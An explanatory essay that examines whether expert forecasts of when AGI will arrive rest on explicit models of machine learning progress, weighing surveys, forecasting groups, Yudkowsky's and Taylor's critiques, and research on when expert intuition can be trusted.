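# Do expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive rest on evidence about machine learning progress?

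## What an AGI forecast says, and how far apart experts are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Today's leading AI systems are built with machine learning, in which developers train a program on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Several of the companies that build these systems say AGI is their goal. Researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters publish dates for its arrival, which range from next year to the second half of the century or later, even though they all see much the same systems.

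This spread has led to a dispute about how experts arrive at their dates. Critics say that most of the dates, near and far, come without any model of how machine learning advances. Others reply that experts can know their field well without writing a model down. The dispute is hard to settle partly because two people who both say "AGI by 2040" may have different events in mind, and different odds.

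### Dates and distributions

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a probability distribution that gives, for each future year, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. People usually quote only the median, the year by which that chance reaches 50%, but two forecasts with the same median can differ greatly in other years. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027, twenty years before the median.

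Some median dates also assume that AGI arrives by a certain year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 round, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the panel's 50% mark (2050) and its 75% mark (2065). That puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers, but it is about seven years later than the headline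 date.

Newspapers have also confused the median with the mode, the most likely year. In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people very soon. The authors' mode was 2027, but Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, had a median of 2028, and Eli Lifland, another, had a median of 2031. The medians were later than the mode because the forecasts had a long tail of late years. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a large delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that the articles attributed the output on its website to Kokotajlo, when it came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

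AI Impacts collects three pairs from each survey respondent, each a year and a probability. To get a median, analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Both steps take judgment, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

### What the date is a date of

AGI has no standard threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI's sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work". Another requires changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

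AI Impacts asks about two milestones instead of using the term AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The AI Futures Project uses "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. LEAP's more detailed definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. LEAP panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first does.

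Some researchers think AGI already exists, at least under a loose definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI only as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026) reports that 22.3% answered that AGI exists and 3.9% that nobody can ever build it. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, but it does show how broadly the term AGI can be used.

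Even with a fixed threshold for AGI, a forecast date can refer to when the capability first exists (perhaps only inside the company that built it), when it is widely used in products and workplaces, or when it measurably affects productivity and jobs. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast economic effects. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major change in employment until 2045 could therefore both be right.

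The best-known case for slow change, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mostly about AI's use and economic effect. They argue that, as with electricity and the internet, methods may improve quickly, but firms still have to turn them into products, and workers and institutions take years to reorganise around those products. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories. Research cited by Sarma and colleagues found that sector-wide productivity gains in US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may spread faster, since software needs no new wiring and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A reader can accept the comparison with electricity and still expect some laboratory to have AGI by 2030.

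### Current dates

The nearest dates come from forecasters who revised them in November 2026. The evaluation group METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as a sign that AI was already speeding up its own development. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was still the end of 2028.

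The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in the same week. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had put superintelligence most of a decade or more away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, had publicly argued for timelines of several decades, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029.

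Heads of laboratories tend to give early dates, though they differ. In jdinkla's compilation of public predictions, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in 2026 or 2027, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that AGI might come within five years, given one or two more breakthroughs. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

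Larger groups generally give later dates. AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports that the survey's median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the first three rounds used nearly identical questions, so new wording is unlikely to explain the drop between them. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who signs up, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The forecast for an easier Metaculus question, on "weakly general AI", was October 2027 in jdinkla's compilation.

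| Forecaster, and when | Date | What must have happened by then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors, November 2026 | 2027 | A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, absent a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field | Patel's November essay |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | About 2031 | AGI, in Hassabis's usual sense of all the cognitive abilities people have | jdinkla |
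| Metaculus, early 2026 | About 2033 | AGI by the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | Sarma and colleagues |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 | Full automation | Patel's November debate |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Portfolio |
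| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute |

### How much of the gap definitions explain

The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by half a century. The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart, more than twice the gap between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the LEAP experts' 2050.

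The later date for FAOL is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues account for it by treating FAOL as a forecast of economic deployment. But Sandkühler and colleagues describe the question as being about when occupations become fully *automatable*, which is a matter of capability. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report. Its medians for the 2023 survey match the original paper, but in one place it gives that survey a definition of HLMI from an older one.) According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large and think the wording of the questions may contribute, so the 56 years are best read as an upper limit on what definitions explain.

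Experts would still disagree widely even if they agreed on one definition. AI Impacts remarked of its 2023 results that individuals "disagreed a lot" on the same question. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Their paper reviews other people's work and does not test this claim. One well-documented case is the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model to forecast the same milestone, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

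In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project traced most of the gap to two inputs. Kokotajlo thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5 months, which accounts for about four months of the difference. The two close colleagues also disagreed about how long a task AI must complete, with 80% success, before it could replace the engineers, a threshold nobody has measured. Kokotajlo chose a task that would take a skilled person one year and Lifland chose one that would take 125 years, which accounts for another fourteen months.

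Forecasts differ more between groups, and definitions sometimes make the gaps harder to explain. After the April revision, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI were roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. The LEAP experts gave 2050 for AGI in the same season, even though their AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, while TED-AI must equal the very best. The panel also requires commercial release, moderate cost and general agreement, which could add several years but are unlikely to account for the seventeen between Lifland's median and 2050.

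Forecasts still differed after the news about Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the same METR report by putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A year earlier, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) had interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers disagreed on timelines, and academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff about explosive growth.

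### What a date can rest on

An explicit model is a written account that links measurable inputs or trends to a capability threshold, so that others can check its assumptions and derive a date. A chart of rising test scores is not an explicit model unless someone also specifies which score would amount to AGI and why. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and the AI Futures Project's model are both explicit. An explicit model can still be wrong. METR objects that a single uncertain input can move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049, a weakness METR could find only because it could inspect the model.

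Many AGI dates rest on tacit judgment, historical analogy or deference to other people. Tacit judgment is a feel for the field that a forecaster cannot fully put into words. Narayanan and Kapoor use historical analogy when they reason from electrification, as does Patel in taking the speed of AI's advance in mathematics as a guide to AI research. Lifland's forecasts are an example of deference. Lifland's 2021 timeline, with a median of 2060, roughly followed that of the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky, and Lifland attributes a later move to 2035 at least partly to time spent around people with shorter timelines.

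Even people who build models mix these sources. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its model's output next to each author's final forecast. The model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030. Brendan Halstead felt this was too confident and lowered it to 60%, citing unknown factors among other reasons. Kokotajlo had to enter how fast AI's boost to programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he entered five, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that the growth was slower.

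## The charge that stated dates rest on no model of progress

A harsher view is that most people who give dates for AGI have no reasoning to show, unlike forecasters who explain at least some of how they mix a model with intuition and deference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, made this charge in 2017 against researchers who said AGI was far away. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, made a similar charge against people who said it was near.

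### Yudkowsky's case against distant dates

Yudkowsky's essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, mainly argues against waiting to start work on AGI safety. Some researchers held that AGI was too distant for such work to be useful, which implied that some later event would make it clear to everyone when to start. Yudkowsky thought no such event would come. He drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. In the follow-up experiments, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and can leave without embarrassment. He argues that AGI has no such alarm, so the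 dates experts give for it depend heavily on which opinions are respectable.

Yudkowsky then tries to show that a confident "decades away" carries little information. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that many people who said "fifty years" were right, but he argues that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same fifty years before an invention as two years before. He adds that the date of an invention depends on whoever knows the most, and nearly every expert knows less than that person.

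In popular articles, heads of AI laboratories gave three main reasons for thinking AGI distant: they did not know how to build it with present methods, even modest results took gruelling work, and their systems were still stupid in ways that outsiders did not notice. All three reasons describe the field as it is now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go before a single computer science graduate, using modern tools, could do in a week anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. If tools improve that quickly, the difficulty of a task today is a poor guide to its difficulty a few years later. Yet Yudkowsky thinks that researchers who say "decades" are reporting how long AGI would take them with their current tools.

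His evidence that researchers think this way is their articles, which dwell on present difficulty and never mention correcting for it. He has no interviews or survey to support the claim.

The historical cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. Yudkowsky picked them knowing how they ended, and a forecaster can, without being careless, keep saying "fifty years" until the invention arrives. A commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, someone who gives an invention a 2% chance of arriving in any given year will expect a fifty-year wait every year until it arrives. That person has a model, though a crude one. It implies a chance of 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, that the invention arrives within two years, so one such forecaster in 25 should be as surprised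 as Wright was. But nobody using this model could be certain that the invention wouldn't arrive soon, and Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing that certainty.

### The question to the panel

The best-known part of the essay is an anecdote about a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of the panelists gave tentative answers.

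One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences where only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. At the time, AI systems scored 50% to 60%, hardly better than guessing, and the panelist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years.

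Both answers seem to have held up. A few months after the panel, a paper reported a score of about 70% on Winograd schemas, but no score had passed 80% when the two years ran out around the end of 2018. Language models passed 90% during 2019. Handling dishes took robots much longer. By early 2026 the robotics company Figure had shown a humanoid robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher without human control, though one demonstration is not enough to tell how often such a robot breaks dishes.

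So the two panelists who answered had some feel for near-term progress, even if the predicted Winograd limit held for only about a year past the deadline. Yudkowsky, who published before the deadline, said he cared about the silence rather than the accuracy of the answers. He argued that anyone whose model can rule out AGI for decades should be able to rule out much lesser feats over two years, and should have a list ready. Since the panelists had no list, he concluded that they had been agreeing with each other without consulting any model: "I think we're looking at no models."

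This goes too far. A researcher can have good reason to think that AGI needs several more discoveries and still have no idea which will come first. Yudkowsky also asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which is the hardest one to be confident about because it is only just beyond what the field might do. The panelists could have named dozens if he had asked for any impossible feat. He mentions that Demis Hassabis was present, so anyone who named too easy a feat risked seeing DeepMind achieve it. Fear of embarrassment, which the essay treats as a strong force, could explain some of the silence. In a separate reply to Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that experts can have a model they are unable to state.

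Yudkowsky also cited the gap between survey forecasts for machines doing every task and for machines doing every occupation, which were 44 and 121 years in the 2016 round. Commenters pointed out that people asked about occupations had first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when one that they expected to take especially long would be. To be consistent, they would then have had to give a later date for "all occupations".

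Yudkowsky gave no date for AGI in the essay, though it is often read as an argument that AGI is near. In a parenthesis he extended the charge to people who say AGI is near, and he doubted that anyone could predict when such an invention would arrive more than a year or two ahead.

### Taylor's case against near dates

Taylor's *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) begins with an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. Taylor described this to a colleague, who called it a really good lie because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation.

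The essay then turns to money. A project leader who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is close. Taylor's main example is the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain would exist by 2019. The European Union backed it with what Taylor gives as 1.3 billion euros. (Taylor adds that people widely considered it a failure by 2013, which must be too early, since the EU's funding only began that year.)

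Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. It cost about $400 million and missed most of its larger goals. The project alarmed people in the United States and helped bring about a research consortium and a large military programme there. Taylor quotes a 1992 New York Times article in which some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to get government support. Taylor heard the same reasoning in people who said somebody else would soon build AGI, so their own side had to build it first.

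Taylor's last piece of evidence is how the field has treated its critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods then in use could not lead to general intelligence, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus tweeted that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now seemed to share doubts that Marcus had been voicing for years. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, replied that he and Bengio were at least trying to fix the problem. A DeepMind researcher told Marcus to criticise the field through conference papers instead of the New Yorker. Taylor thought such responses filtered which criticisms the field accepted. If critics may speak only when they have a better method to offer, he argued, each accepted criticism comes with a new reason to expect AGI soon.

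Taylor claims that social pressure distorts estimates, "especially towards shorter timelines", and that many people have been duped as a result. Taylor cites a poll in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. Taylor does not accuse most people of conscious lying, having thought self-deception far more common. Taylor also does not deny that deep learning was a major advance or that narrow AI could change the world within 20 years. AGI might arrive in that time, Taylor allows, and a few researchers might have private evidence for this, though Taylor thought it unlikely.

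### Bias in both directions

The first objection in the comment thread came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who years later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. He also thought an equally persuasive essay could be written about bias towards *long* timelines. If the same sort of evidence would turn up whether or not short timelines were inflated, finding it should not change anyone's mind. Alexander suggested it would be better to survey AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

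Other commenters described incentives in the opposite direction, for researchers to say that AGI was far away. One argued that this was the respectable view within the field, because researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and feared that talk of AGI would bring on another. The commenter linked to statements by LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton that AGI was far away. Another commenter pointed out that a researcher who calls AGI unrealistic but promises great things from narrow AI gets most of the prestige and funding without having to think about the dangers.

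The Marcus episode was the weakest of Taylor's examples. Zachary Lipton, one of the people whose tweets Taylor had quoted, politely objected that context was missing. He said he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus, who sometimes spoke of it as fairly near. Others thought the tweets were a quarrel about who deserved credit for the doubts. Taylor replied that the field's rules for criticism could favour short timelines whatever the critics themselves believed. That is possible, but an exchange between people who mostly thought AGI was distant is poor evidence for it.

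Taylor did not accept that the biases cancel out. A court hears one side's case without assuming that the other side's is equally good, and Taylor said it would have been impossible to write as compelling an essay on the opposite bias without lying. Even if there were also pressure towards late dates, the pressure towards early dates would remain. This is right, but it means that someone has to measure both pressures, which neither Taylor nor the commenters did.

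Alexander also objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor kept conflating fraud with the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning, and he expanded on this in a separate essay, *Against Lie Inflation*. Taylor answered that people can see Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme without knowing how conscious he was of lying. But investigators could check Madoff's accounts and find the money missing, whereas nobody in 2019 could check a forecast that AGI would arrive by 2039. The examples in Taylor's essay blur the same distinction. Taylor called the Cold War "missile gap" a lie by the US Air Force, but a commenter noted that the linked source described faulty intelligence which politicians then exploited.

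Later events have made the essay's tone harder to defend. Six years afterwards, one commenter admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and wrote that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction. This does not show that the boosters had a model of progress, since people can be right for bad reasons. In August 2025 the writer Zack Davis summarised Taylor's argument in an email to a New York Times reporter, but did not know whether Taylor still held it. The email is published in Davis (2025), *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*.

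### The charge since 2025

The most persistent recent critic of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon is probably Yarrow Bouchard, a Canadian blogger. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. She argues mainly that general intelligence requires fast and efficient learning, and that current systems learn extremely slowly and will still do so if they are made larger. In other posts she has called all AGI forecasts unrigorous, including the later dates that most experts give. She asks why the present evidence should point to AGI in 7 years when it would fit 17 or 170 just as well.

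That is a fair question to ask anyone who gives a narrow range of dates, and Bouchard's own forecast is very narrow. If nobody can tell 7 years from 170, it is hard to see how anyone could rule out the first 7 with 99.9% confidence. The Metaculus median implies nearly even odds by the end of 2032, though for an easier version of AGI. Moving from even odds to 1 in 1,000 would take evidence about a thousand times more likely to turn up if AGI is distant than if it is close. An argument about slow learning would have to be very secure to provide evidence that strong.

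One piece of Bouchard's evidence is also out of date. In April 2025 she pointed out that the leading models scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The best models now solve most of them. She said that even a perfect score would not amount to AGI, but that a high score would show progress towards it, and that a failure to get one over the next several years would show that progress was slow.

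Other recent critics go further and reject forecasting itself. Landau Taylor, in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, argues against forecasting AI timelines, though one reader objected that the argument places the burden of proof on only one side. In popular commentary the charge becomes psychological. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer calls the hunger for deliverance through AI "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual", and says the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. This is also a forecast, and its model is that things stay the same. As Davis points out, a person who doubts that a trend will continue is also making an uncertain argument about probabilities and has to defend it.

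Oren Etzioni, a leading figure in the field as head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the same complaint. In O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism*, he objects that neither side in the argument over AI's dangers "has the data to base their conclusions on". Yet in Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he forecasts that human-level AI will not be here even in 20 years, because progress is slow. That reason supplies only half of a model, the rate of progress. To get a date from it, he would also have needed an estimate of how far the field still had to go.

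Today the most respected sceptics tend to dispute the substance of the forecasts. LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, doubt near dates because of their views on how intelligence works. METR also objected to the substance of the AI Futures Project's model. In December 2025 the project added a disclaimer to *AI 2027* saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The charge that forecasters like these have no model is plainly false, but critics can still object that the model's most important inputs are guesses.

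### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of this argument repeats itself without resolution because "they have no model" can mean that the forecaster has no model, has one but keeps it private, or has published one that is not the real source of the belief.

To show that a forecaster has no model, a critic would have to ask questions that anyone with a model could answer, such as what is very unlikely to happen in the next two years, what result would move the date by five years, and whether the date would stay the same if the question were reworded. Yudkowsky tested a panel this way, but with a single question, put without warning to a few people in public. Much of his other evidence is that he had never seen the experts' reasoning written down, which would be equally true if they had kept it to themselves. He also writes that the question sent the panelists back to their "rough,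 scarce-formed intuitive models". By that account they had models, though poor ones, and had not been using them when they agreed that AGI was far off.

A private model is harder to test, since its owner can always say that the reasons are too dangerous to publish. But the owner can still write down specific predictions, seal them, and open them after the date has passed. Commenters on Taylor's essay suggested that two people who distrust each other can ask a third whom both trust to look at the secret reasons. They also suggested that a forecaster can publish the whole probability distribution, along with how much of it rests on private arguments and how much on public ones such as the track record of similar technologies. The organisation in Taylor's story apparently did none of this, which justifies giving its date little weight but does not show that it was lying. Trusting hidden reasons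 can also lead to mistakes. By one commenter's account, the United States justified the Space Shuttle with cost savings that did not add up, and the Soviet Union built a copy because it assumed that there must be a secret purpose.

The last claim, that a published model did not produce the forecaster's belief, is about cause, and a chart or spreadsheet cannot settle it. A critic would need to know what the forecaster believed before building the model and whether that belief changes when the inputs do. It would also help to know whether the forecaster would have published a result of 2070. Lifland's admission of deference and Halstead's adjustment of the model's output are evidence of this sort, and we know about both because the forecasters volunteered them. A model built to justify an existing belief can still be good, and once it is public, people who don't share the belief can check its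 inputs and compare its predictions with what happens.

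## The reply that experts know more than they write down

The lack of a written model behind a forecast date does not show that the forecaster lacks relevant knowledge. In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky that most talk about AGI does not rest on models of machine learning, but he thought the panel's silence was weak evidence for this.

### Long-range models and short-range questions

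A panelist with a perfect model of AI progress could calculate the chance that a robot would put away the dishes within two years and answer, say, 3.74%. Yudkowsky instead asked for the *least impressive* feat that panelists were "very confident" nobody could achieve in that time. That question is much harder, because the panelist would have to search through every feat the model covers. The panelist would also have to guess whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%, and whether "impressive" meant hard for researchers or surprising to the public. One commenter, who had a doctorate in physics, could not hold the whole question in mind at once.

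A panelist would also get little credit for a good answer. Someone who rules out a score of 80% looks merely lucky if machines then reach 78%. The famous researchers stopped to think, and two of them answered tentatively, which Mowshowitz thought was what an audience should hope to see.

Mowshowitz also doubted that long-range forecasts have to rest on short-range ones. A researcher might believe that problems will get exponentially harder, that even the fastest plausible progress leaves decades of work, or that AGI will need something other than machine learning. These beliefs set only a loose upper limit on how much progress to expect in the next two years. A researcher who holds them can also treat a new success as evidence about one problem rather than about the speed of the field. For example, the machine victories over people at Go and two-player poker may have shown that well-defined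 contests are easier than they looked. Mowshowitz had watched two well-informed people try to find the source of their disagreement about timelines, and short-term predictions never came up.

A commenter objected that nothing could refute a forecaster who explains away every success like this. The commenter added that anyone who moves the date later when AI disappoints must also move it earlier when AI succeeds. This is right, but the moves can be small. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 30%, and thinks that some impressive result has a 60% chance of arriving next year if AGI is that near and a 50% chance if it isn't. The result would raise the 30% to 34%, and its absence would lower it to 26%. Ten such results in a row would raise it to 73% if each was separate evidence. So a sceptic can reasonably change a forecast only slightly after AI's success at Go, but should change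 it much more after a long run of successes in different areas.

Mowshowitz suspected that most of the panelists said "decades" because it was the safe answer: "Models might exist, but why let them change your answer?" He did not claim that they had models like these. His essay weakens Yudkowsky's evidence, but it does not show that experts' dates are based on knowledge.

### What practitioners can know

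The best support for this reply comes from research on other professions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of expert intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and others who used it successfully. Their 2009 paper on when to trust such intuition, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but researchers identified a range of cues by taking them through specific cases. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers then turned into a training programme.

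This is tacit knowledge, and AI researchers plausibly have some too. Many promising ideas in the field fail when someone tries them, as Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) note in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, and each failure uses up labour and computing power. The people who ran those experiments know which methods failed and how much the next attempt is likely to require, while outsiders mainly see the methods that worked well enough to publish. Staff at the leading laboratories also use models before the public does, and know what their colleagues plan to train next. Anthropic's programmers, for instance, could feel how much AI was speeding up their work before outside forecasters saw any survey of them.

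Researchers call part of this knowledge "research taste". *TastyBench*, a project to measure it in language models, defines it as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one component, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Human experts and AI models worked on eight open-ended research problems, and the same AI coding agent ran the experiments each model designed. Reaching the same score with half the experimental computing time counted as having twice the taste. By this measure, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste shown in the best human attempt on each problem (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37).

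So taste is a real skill that we can measure without asking people to explain it, though people are no longer the best at it. But being good at choosing the next experiment is different from knowing how many more experiments AGI will take.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. A nurse notices that an infant is sick much as anyone notices that a friend looks tired. Developing this skill requires an environment regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues. Poker players can develop real skill even though the outcomes are uncertain, because good bets pay off over many hands. Kahneman and Klein don't expect such skill in people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts, because they think those fields offer hardly any useful cues.

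They also warn against taking confidence as a sign of skill. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain. By the same reasoning, a researcher's confidence that AGI is five or fifty years away is not evidence for either date.

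The psychologist James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions by comparing professions. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argues that competence depends partly on whether the task is suitable, however much the expert knows. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform poorly. Shanteau found that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same, they agree about what they are looking at, the task repeats, feedback is available and the problem can be broken into parts.

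Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe most professions have it. Weather forecasters are a well-measured example. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that their temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. So whether AI researchers count as experts matters less than which of their forecasts involve the kind of task that experts predict accurately.

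### From the next training run to AGI

Predictions about next month's training run come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, and seem to meet both, at least while the training recipe stays familiar. A team about to train a model has usually trained smaller ones with a similar recipe, and it can compare its prediction with the result within weeks. Someone who makes one such prediction a month will have checked sixty of them after five years.

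New methods are harder to predict, even for people who work on them. Wen and colleagues gave 25 researchers in natural language processing descriptions of two ideas from their own area, such as two ways of making a model reason better, and asked which had scored higher in published tests. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best researcher in each area did better, at 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those people after seeing the scores, which inflates the figure. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of shared judgment because five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

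The sample is small enough that the group's real accuracy could be over 60%. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each judgment, and the pairs were harder than most. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that working in a field is enough to develop a feel for what will succeed.

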